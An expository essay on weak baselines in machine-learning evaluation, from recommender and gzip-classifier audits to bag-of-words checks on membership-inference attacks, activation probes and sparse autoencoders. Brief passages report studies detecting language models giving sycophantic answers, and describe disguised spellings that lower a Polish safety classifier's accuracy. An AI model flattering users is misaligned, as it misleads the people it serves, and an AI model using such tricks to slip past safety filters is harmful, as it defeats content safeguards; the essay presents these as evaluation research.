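*On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, a paper by Google researchers, reran the baselines on MovieLens 10M, a collection of film ratings on which new recommender methods had reported steady progress for about five years. It concentrates on matrix factorisation, which gives every user and film a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Newer papers had reported an average error of 0.8197 for a Bayesian version of this method. Rerunning it, the Google team got 0.7633, slightly better than the best new method,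 at 0.7634. Adding features known from a contest a decade earlier, such as the date of each rating, lowered the error to 0.7485.

Two existing baselines, with errors of 0.8256 and 0.803, were essentially the same method under different names, so the gap between them was already a warning that at least one was badly set up. The Google team got 0.7720 from the same method after trying only eight combinations of settings, which they had chosen from experience with similar data. The number of trials is therefore an incomplete measure of tuning effort, since a large search over the wrong range may never reach a good setting.

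The published errors also had small standard deviations, 0.0004 in one case for the Bayesian method. That method's shortfall was 0.0564, about 140 times as large. Repeated runs had measured the noise precisely but had not corrected the shortfall.

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to reproduce 18 neural recommendation methods, presented at four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, from the original code and data. They succeeded with seven, then tuned several simple methods with 35 trials each and tested them in the same way as the networks. The simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. The remaining network clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

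In one 2018 paper, a neural method had beaten every baseline on three datasets. On one of these, Epinions, it put the right item among a user's top five recommendations 42.0% of the time. Recommending the same popular items to everyone did so 54.3% of the time, but the original paper had not included this baseline. The audit kept the networks' published settings, so neural recommenders might still win with more tuning. It also provides no evidence about the 11 papers that the team could not reproduce. An extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

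### Audits in other fields

In computer vision, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) describe in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* a re-evaluation of six methods for locating objects in images. After fair tuning, the oldest method, from 2016, averaged 61.2, while the five later ones, each presented as an improvement on it, averaged 59.2 to 60.9. In physics, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 papers claiming that machine learning beats a standard numerical method at solving equations of fluid flow, and judged that 60 had compared against a weak baseline.

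In *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) checked whether 121 supervised learning papers from the 2017 NeurIPS conference included the necessary comparisons. They found that 55% included a state-of-the-art baseline, 9% included a naive baseline such as guessing, and 32% reported confidence intervals. Only 3% compared methods with a formal test. The review did not check whether the baselines had been tuned, so at most 55% of the papers had strong ones.

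The newest and largest audit, *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026), used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers about graphs (data with links between items). In 67.1% of the papers the analysis covered, at least one method scored significantly worse than it had in an earlier paper. In 38.5% of cases, the better score would have closed at least half the gap to the best known result for any method.

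The 67.1% probably exaggerates the problem. One low score is enough to count a paper, and the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. A paper with ten scores, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 40% chance of at least one. The best recorded score is also the highest of many attempts, so it is partly luck. Ritzert adds that the pipeline may sometimes combine results from incompatible tests. The 38.5% is harder to explain away, since small chance differences rarely close half of such a gap.

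Ritzert also checked how often graph methods beat a plain neural network that ignores the links. In 57.3% of the papers that used Cornell, an old dataset with text features, every graph method scored below the plain network's best recorded score. Similarly, word-count models had beaten the graph-based text classifier TextGCN. Outdated scores were less common on the Open Graph Benchmark, which has a public leaderboard showing the current best scores.

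### The gzip classifier

Simple methods can benefit from a faulty comparison too. In December 2022, Zhiying Jiang and colleagues posted *Less is More* (2022), a text classifier that fits in about fifteen lines of Python and has no parameters to train. It uses gzip, the common file-compression program. Gzip saves space by replacing a repeated string with a pointer to an earlier copy, so two texts that share phrases take less space together than apart. If $C(x)$ is the compressed length of text $x$ and $xy$ is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

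$$\text{NCD}(x,y)=\frac{C(xy)-\min(C(x),C(y))}{\max(C(x),C(y))}.$$

Suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes. If they share many phrases and compress together to 150 bytes, the distance is 50/120 = 0.42. If they share almost nothing and compress together to 215 bytes, it is 0.96. The classifier computes the distance from a new document to every training document and gives the new document the label of the nearest ones.

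The idea was not new. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) cites several earlier works on classifying text by compression, and *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (2020) describes a study by Delany and Bridge that had already used gzip in this way. The paper drew attention when it appeared at a leading conference in July 2023 for its claim that gzip beat BERT on five datasets unlike BERT's pretraining text, four of them in languages with few resources. Within days, the code had more than 1,500 stars on GitHub.

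Ken Schutte soon checked the code and found that it scored the classifier too generously. The classifier used the labels of the two nearest training documents, and when they disagreed, the code counted the answer as correct if either label was right. The other classifiers in the comparison were scored on a single prediction per document. Suppose that, of 100 test documents, both neighbours are right for 60, one is right for 20 and neither is right for 20. The lenient rule gives 80% accuracy, while breaking ties at random gives 70% on average.

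Schutte also found that the training and test documents in the Filipino dataset were the same. This helps a nearest-neighbour method more than any other, because each test document has a copy in the training set at a distance near zero. The three-part formula covers neither flaw, because it assumes that researchers score both methods by the same rule on clean data.

Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, then asked whether compression was doing anything special. Opitz kept the nearest-neighbour method but replaced compression with sets of words:

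$$d(x,y)=2-\frac{|x|+|y|}{|x\cup y|},$$

where $|x|$ is the number of different words in $x$ and $|x\cup y|$ the number in both texts together. For "the team won the match" and "the team lost", the distance is 2 − (4 + 3)/5 = 0.6. This simple distance could do better than gzip, and a linear classifier on a bag of words had a larger advantage still. Delany and Bridge had found the opposite for gzip and bag-of-words distances, so the ranking of the two distances probably depends on the data and on the details of each.

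A linear classifier also takes far less computation to run than the gzip method. On Yahoo Answers, with 1.4 million training documents and 60,000 test documents, the gzip method would have to compress 84 billion document pairs.

*Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* (2024) replaced gzip with language models, which can compress text much better, and found that compression rate alone did not predict accuracy. The gzip paper had a scoring bug even though Jimmy Lin of the University of Waterloo, who co-wrote it, had written the best-known recent complaint about weak baselines in retrieval five years earlier.

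### Why weak baselines persist

*The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, 2018) examined two recent neural papers. In one, the simplest baseline was well tuned, but RM3 was built on a weaker keyword formula, and a better RM3 matched the new network. In the other, the baselines were described as very strong, but the best of them scored 0.250 and the best network scored 0.272, while a tuned RM3 scored 0.299 on the same data splits.

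Lin did not suspect misconduct. A new method usually needs a "win" to get into a leading conference, and tuning the baseline makes that win smaller. Researchers who see a surprisingly low score for their new network will look for a bug, but they have much less reason to question a low score for the SVM.

Papers that copy a weak baseline's score from earlier work repeat the error. If a network beats an untuned SVM by 83 to 80, and a later network beats the first by 84 to 83, both papers report their gains accurately, even if a tuned SVM would have scored 85. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues describe how this continues when papers on new neural methods compare them only with other neural methods. The weak SVM drops out of the tables, and researchers have little reason to rerun it.

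However, Lin praised the custom in natural language processing of starting with the results table copied from the previous paper, because it stops authors from leaving out strong competitors.

Researchers get little credit for improving the scores of old methods. The Google team compared MovieLens with the Netflix Prize, a contest that paid for the lowest error on a similar task, whatever the method. Contestants kept working on plain matrix factorisation and lowered its error from 0.9094 to 0.8985 on one test set. The contest's leading score took a year to improve by a similar amount. On MovieLens, where the reward was a publication, the reported score for matrix factorisation stayed poor for years. The two datasets differ in other ways, but the basic methods were the same, so incentives are a plausible explanation for the difference.

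Selective publication also makes noise look like progress. Suppose ten teams each invent a method that is exactly as good as a strong baseline, and noise moves each measured gain by about one point. The largest of the ten gains will average about 1.5 points. If only that team publishes, readers see a gain of about 1.5 points from a method that is no better than the baseline, even though no team did anything wrong.

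Armstrong and colleagues wanted reviewers to stop accepting significant improvements over poor baselines as sufficient. They built a public database of retrieval scores so that anyone could compare a new result with earlier ones. They also recognized that researchers might avoid it, because few new methods were competitive with the established systems and a paper that admitted this risked immediate rejection.

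### Can a method be valuable before it wins?

Researchers who work on new methods reasonably reply that an unfamiliar approach is usually immature, and that requiring it to beat methods refined over decades would end most lines of research before they produced useful results. Lin accepts this. When researchers introduced language models to retrieval in the 1990s, it was unclear whether the models ranked documents better than the established formulas, but they gave the field a new way of thinking about search.

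Later events support the reply. A year after his 2018 article, Lin recanted in *The neural hype, justified!* (posted online in 2021), citing the exciting progress of the preceding months. In Yang and colleagues' audit, their tuned RM3 scored 0.451 on a measure of the top 20 results and their best combination with DRMM scored 0.472, compared with 0.538 reported for a 2019 model that used BERT. Anyone who had concluded from the weak baselines that neural ranking was a dead end would have been wrong within a year. But much of the improvement came from pretraining, which the earlier ranking models had lacked, so their inflated gains were no evidence that the improvement was coming.

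The reply therefore applies to claims such as "this design is worth exploring", "it is faster" or "it explains why some queries fail", but not to "our method outperforms existing ones by four points" or to advice that practitioners should switch. Those are claims about present performance, and a weak baseline makes them false or at least unsupported. The Google team made the same distinction about MovieLens, where they thought the newer work had produced many useful techniques despite its misleading scores.

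A method that loses on its own can also be useful in combination with others if it makes different mistakes. In *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling*, Herel and Mikolov (2023) propose that researchers publish their model's predicted probabilities on the validation and test sets along with their code, so that anyone can average them with the predictions of existing models and see whether the result improves. They report that this approach improved the best results on several language-modelling benchmarks by up to 10%, and argue that it would let researchers publish a model that doesn't set a record alone.

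A paper that reports a gain from combining a new network with a baseline also needs that baseline to be strong. If the network scores 84, a tuned SVM scores 86 and the two together score 88, the network has added something the SVM lacked. If the SVM was untuned and scored 80, the same network might raise the combined score to 85 only by correcting errors that a better $C$ would have fixed.

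## Bag-of-words baselines as a check on claims about language models

A bag-of-words baseline can also check claims that a detector has found something hidden about a language model, such as which texts it was trained on or whether it is flattering the user. A classifier that uses only the words in the text and has no access to the model shows how much of the detector's score can be achieved without hidden information.

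### The argument and its limits

1. A method with access to a language model reaches a score $S$ on a set of labelled texts.
2. A classifier with access only to the words reaches a score $T$ on the same texts.
3. Access to the model cannot explain $T$, because the second classifier had none.
4. A score of $T$ or less is therefore no evidence that the method uses anything in the model. Only the part of $S$ above $T$ is.

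*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies this argument by measuring the evidence as the best detector's score minus the strongest baseline's. The baselines are the majority class and classifiers trained on the question text, including TF-IDF with logistic regression.

The subtraction works only if the baseline is good, because $T$ is a lower limit on how well words alone can do, and a badly tuned text classifier gives the model too much credit. That study fixed the logistic regression's $C$ at 1, and the formula compares this one classifier with the best of many detectors, one per layer of the network. If researchers pick the best layer on the test data, some of the difference is due to chance. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of when a model should step in and when it should stay silent, avoids this by choosing the layer using only the training folds.

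Two classifiers can get the same score in different ways. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 texts right. If their errors are independent, both are right on about 64, each is right alone on about 16, and a classifier that used both could beat either. So when a method only matches the text classifier ($S=T$), its score is no evidence of hidden information, but the information may still be there. A more direct test is to add the method's output to the text classifier and check whether the score rises on new texts.

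### Membership inference

Membership inference means trying to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. It could reveal that the data included copyrighted books or test questions. A simple attack computes the probability the model assigns to the text, since training raises the probability of the training texts.

Ideally, the developer randomly holds some documents back before training. If half the test documents are members, then

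$$P(\text{member}\mid x)=\tfrac12$$

for every text $x$, and no text-only classifier can beat a coin toss. Outside researchers seldom have such a split. They usually collect likely members from well-known training sources and non-members from material published after the model's training ended.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, attacked eight membership inference test sets without using the language models under test. They looked for dates, trained bag-of-words classifiers, or picked short sequences of words or characters that were much more common in members (texts from the training data) than in non-members.

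The table reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 50%. It also reports the share of members the attack correctly flags when it wrongly flags 1% or 5% of non-members.

| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Text-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events) | caught at 5% | 43.2 | 94.7 |
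| BookMIA (book excerpts) | AUC | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| Scientific papers, all years against one month | caught at 1% | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| Scientific papers, one month against the next | caught at 1% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | caught at 1% | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Project Gutenberg books | caught at 1% | 18.8 | 55.1 |

The text-only attack scored higher every time, although three margins are under a point. Some of the collections were not public, so Das and colleagues rebuilt them, and those rows compare scores on slightly different data.

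A bag-of-words classifier also learns from labelled members, which a simple probability attack does not need. That advantage cannot explain the WikiMIA result, because a date check that needs no training caught 52.3% of members, more than the best published attack. WikiMIA's members describe events from before 2017 and its non-members describe events from 2023 or later, so the check labels a text a member if its latest date falls before 2023.

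Other cues were harder to foresee. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting term for one conference. Project Gutenberg's book headers had changed a link ending from ".htm" to ".html". LAION-MI was designed to remove such cues by using captions that a classifier found hard to separate on average. But its non-member captions were machine-translated, and the translation program never produced certain characters, such as the non-breaking space.

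In the same week, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same conclusion in *SoK*. Their text-only baseline was a random forest on word counts, and they also tested collections with a random split. The attack scores in the table's first four rows are the ones published with each test set.

| Members and non-members | Text-only AUC | AUC of model-based attacks |
|---|---|---|
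| WikiMIA | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| BookMIA | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Project Gutenberg, full books | 0.997 | 0.86 |
| Scientific papers before and after a release | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Random split of the Pile, six subsets | 0.48 to 0.53 | 0.47 to 0.54 |
| Invented sequences, repeated 1,000 times in training | 0.54 | up to 0.70 |

By their count, researchers had proposed at least ten attacks using test sets with this flaw. The attacks in the fifth row had no such cues to exploit. The Pile is a public training collection with an official random test split. Meeus and colleagues ran eleven attacks on it against a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the attacks did little better than guessing.

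### Test sets without word-level cues

A random split solves the main problem, but a "non-member" may still be partly in the training data because texts on the internet repeat each other. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's held-out Wikipedia articles also occur in the training articles. This overlap makes membership hard to define and could make a working attack appear to fail.

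Removing the overlap can reintroduce word cues. After a strict filter dropped non-members that shared more than a fifth of their seven-word sequences with the training data, the text-only AUC rose to between 0.54 and 0.86, because the remaining documents were unusual. With a milder filter, it stayed close to 0.5 on everything except computer code, where it was 0.68.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that membership inference can work. The developers of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, had allowed researchers to plant artificial sequences in its training data. Other sequences from the same generator served as non-members. The attack that did best on sequences planted 1,000 times had an AUC of 0.70 on those, 0.62 on sequences planted 100 times and 0.54 on sequences planted 10 times. The text-only score was the same at all three levels, so the attack was probably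 detecting memorisation. But the sequences were deliberately strange, so ordinary text should be harder to detect.

Collecting documents from just before and just after the end of training is a compromise. Meeus and colleagues got an AUC of 0.53 from word counts on scientific papers from February and March 2023, and the attacks were again near chance. Das and colleagues searched for rare words and still found a slight cue that distinguished the same two months, so a text-only score near 0.5 doesn't guarantee that a test set is free of such cues.

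When a text-only baseline scores near 1, the test set also cannot show that an attack fails. On WikiMIA the baseline scores 0.99, which leaves an attack almost no room to beat it. Das and colleagues recommend dropping such sets and testing attacks on models trained on data with a published random split, such as the Pile or the larger DataComp collections.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a language model produces a vector for every word piece in a text, and these vectors are called activations. A probe is a classifier, often logistic regression, that predicts a label from activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given word. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

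A language model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot hold more information about a label than the text does. A probe on those activations can show only that the model has put the information into a form that a simple classifier can read. If a classifier trained on word counts does equally well, the probe may be detecting which words occurred.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method had to detect a concept in a text, and most also had to steer a model by making it bring the concept into its answers. The methods had 144 labelled examples per concept, fewer than in most experiments on small text datasets. The test included difficult negatives, in which a related word had another meaning, such as "bank" meaning the side of a river.

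| Method | Detection, AUC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Logistic regression on a bag of words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The winning detector is the crude classifier from the four-document example, applied to activations instead of word weights. It put 5.8% of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order, about a third fewer than the 8.6% for the bag of words. This advantage is real, but it is small compared with the bag of words' own improvement over random guessing, which would misorder half the pairs.

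The bag-of-words classifier may have benefited from how the examples were produced. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, while the ordinary negatives came from the model under study, so the two classes differed in style as well as subject. Wu and colleagues say their classifier exploits statistical biases of generated text, though the same biases could also help a probe.

The SAE scored low partly because its features were poorly described. When labelled examples were used to choose the feature, the SAE's AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as the bag of words. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, made a similar case for steering. They matched features to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. Steering with these features came close to LoRA fine-tuning on several topics but did worse than prompting. Part of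 the gain may come from easier concepts, since their concepts differ from the original 500 and prompting also improved with the simpler labels.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes for detection with five baseline methods that use the same activations. The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, and each baseline had ten settings. For every task, the researchers picked the best method on validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With plentiful, balanced data, they picked the SAE probe on 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also didn't help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, the conditions in which SAEs had seemed most promising.

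How well sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes compared depended on what the baselines could use. When both used only the last token of each text, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. An SAE probe that pooled features over the whole text beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of tasks, but this fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found features that worked much like keywords. One detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences, but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Another separated human-written from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82, mainly by responding to punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space, a kind of shortcut found in other text datasets. Logistic regression on the activations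 also revealed this difference.

SAEs had one advantage. In a grammar dataset, a single SAE feature was better than logistic regression at classifying sentences that appeared to be mislabeled, though the two methods were about equally accurate overall.

### Probes against the words alone

Several studies have compared probes directly with text-only classifiers. The margin varies widely.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses probes to detect answers that tell users what they want to hear. Logistic regression on TF-IDF features of the answers had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.97 for Google's Gemma and 0.84 to 0.88 for Meta's Llama. The probes' AUC was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher for Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 higher for Llama. Sycophantic answers, especially Gemma's, evidently contain wording that helps identify them. A better-tuned text classifier could easily close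 a gap of 0.01 for Gemma.

The gap was wider in *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), which tested recognition of ten emotions. Guessing gives 10% accuracy, while the TF-IDF classifier reached 54.6% and the best probe reached 63.6%. A probe on the model's input vectors, before any layer had combined the words, scored 54.5%, almost the same as TF-IDF, so the other nine points must come from the layers. The best probe also needed fewer labels, scoring 58.7% with 80 examples per emotion, more than TF-IDF scored with the full 320.

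Probes have more room to improve on bag-of-words baselines in sentiment classification. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a probe transferred from one model to another without new labels had an AUC of 0.97 on sentiment, compared with 0.83 for TF-IDF on words and bigrams. The paper attributes the gap to negation and sarcasm. As with the film reviews, some of it may instead come from the language model's knowledge of words that the training texts lack. The comparison also depends on how many labelled examples the baseline has. On toxic comments, TF-IDF had an AUC of 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples and 0.836 with 500.

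*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) makes a more demanding comparison. It trains a probe and several text-only classifiers on the same kind of synthetic conversations, then tests them on other datasets. The best text-only classifier, a TF-IDF SVM, did significantly worse than the probe. This is stronger evidence for probes than a win on data like the training set, because keywords learned from synthetic conversations often fail elsewhere. In many cases, combining a probe with a prompted or fine-tuned language model also beat either one alone, so the two made partly different errors.

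*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) has a useful design for such checks. Its probes predict whether a prompt is unsafe, using 450 examples. The four text-only baselines use single words, words and word pairs, runs of three to five characters, and the prompt's length. The probes have to beat the best baseline, which is the one that uses characters, and an independent set of prompts provides a second test.

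A bag-of-words baseline needs the same text as the model. In *Why2Speak*, probes on the model's activations were only slightly better than TF-IDF before the model wrote out its reasoning, and much better afterwards. The paper concludes that the decision forms during the reasoning. But the TF-IDF classifier used only the prompt, while the later activations also reflected the written reasoning, which might state the decision outright. A TF-IDF classifier on both the prompt and the reasoning would show how much the activations add beyond the text.

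### Safety classifiers

Flagging harmful text does not require hidden information. For a safety classifier, the text-only baseline therefore tests whether the network recognises harmful meaning or only the harmful words that a simpler classifier would recognise.

The Polish classifier in *Baszta* detects hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. On familiar data, the fine-tuned network beat logistic regression on TF-IDF features by only 4.3 points of macro-F1. On Gadzi Język, an outside test set of 520 Polish prompts, most of them phrased as orders to a chatbot, the network scored 0.496 and logistic regression 0.462.

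The developers, at the company Billennium, concluded that the network's real value is in unfamiliar text, though they call its edge there modest. However, the macro-F1 gap was smaller on the outside prompts, at 3.4 points. The micro-F1 gap grew from 7.6 points to 13.6, but micro-F1 is not very informative here because 505 of the 520 prompts carry the crime label. On a 333-prompt portion of the set, giving every prompt only the crime label scores 0.910 micro-F1, higher than either model's score on the full set, and only 0.197 macro-F1.

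The macro-F1 gap is also uncertain. Only four prompts are labelled vulgar and 18 sexual, so a few answers can move the average by several points. When the developers resampled 348 of the prompts, using other cut-offs, the 95% interval for the network's macro-F1 ran from 0.493 to 0.797. With an interval that wide, a difference of 0.034 means little on this test.

With those cut-offs fitted on 172 of the outside prompts, the network's macro-F1 on the rest was 0.699. That would have been a 24-point lead over the linear model's 0.462, but largely because only the network had been tuned. With the same cut-offs, the network also flagged every safe text as crime. With cut-offs fitted on a balanced collection, it wrongly flagged 5.5% of safe texts, and its macro-F1 on the outside prompts fell to 0.496.

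Targeted examples are better evidence of how a model classifies text than these totals are. HateCheck-PL is a set of 3,815 short Polish cases, grouped by the kind of language they test. When a text quoted or mentioned hate speech to condemn it, the network's hate detector was right only 48% to 61% of the time. One would expect this error from a detector that relies on words. The network's detector did better on swearing without hatred, correctly classifying 93% of cases as not hateful.

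Disguised spelling also lowered the network's average macro-F1 on the outside prompts, from 0.496 to 0.405 across six kinds of alteration, such as inserted spaces and letters from other alphabets. Restoring ordinary spelling before classification raised it to 0.473. The developers created the alterations themselves, so an attacker who knew about the clean-up step would probably lower the score further.
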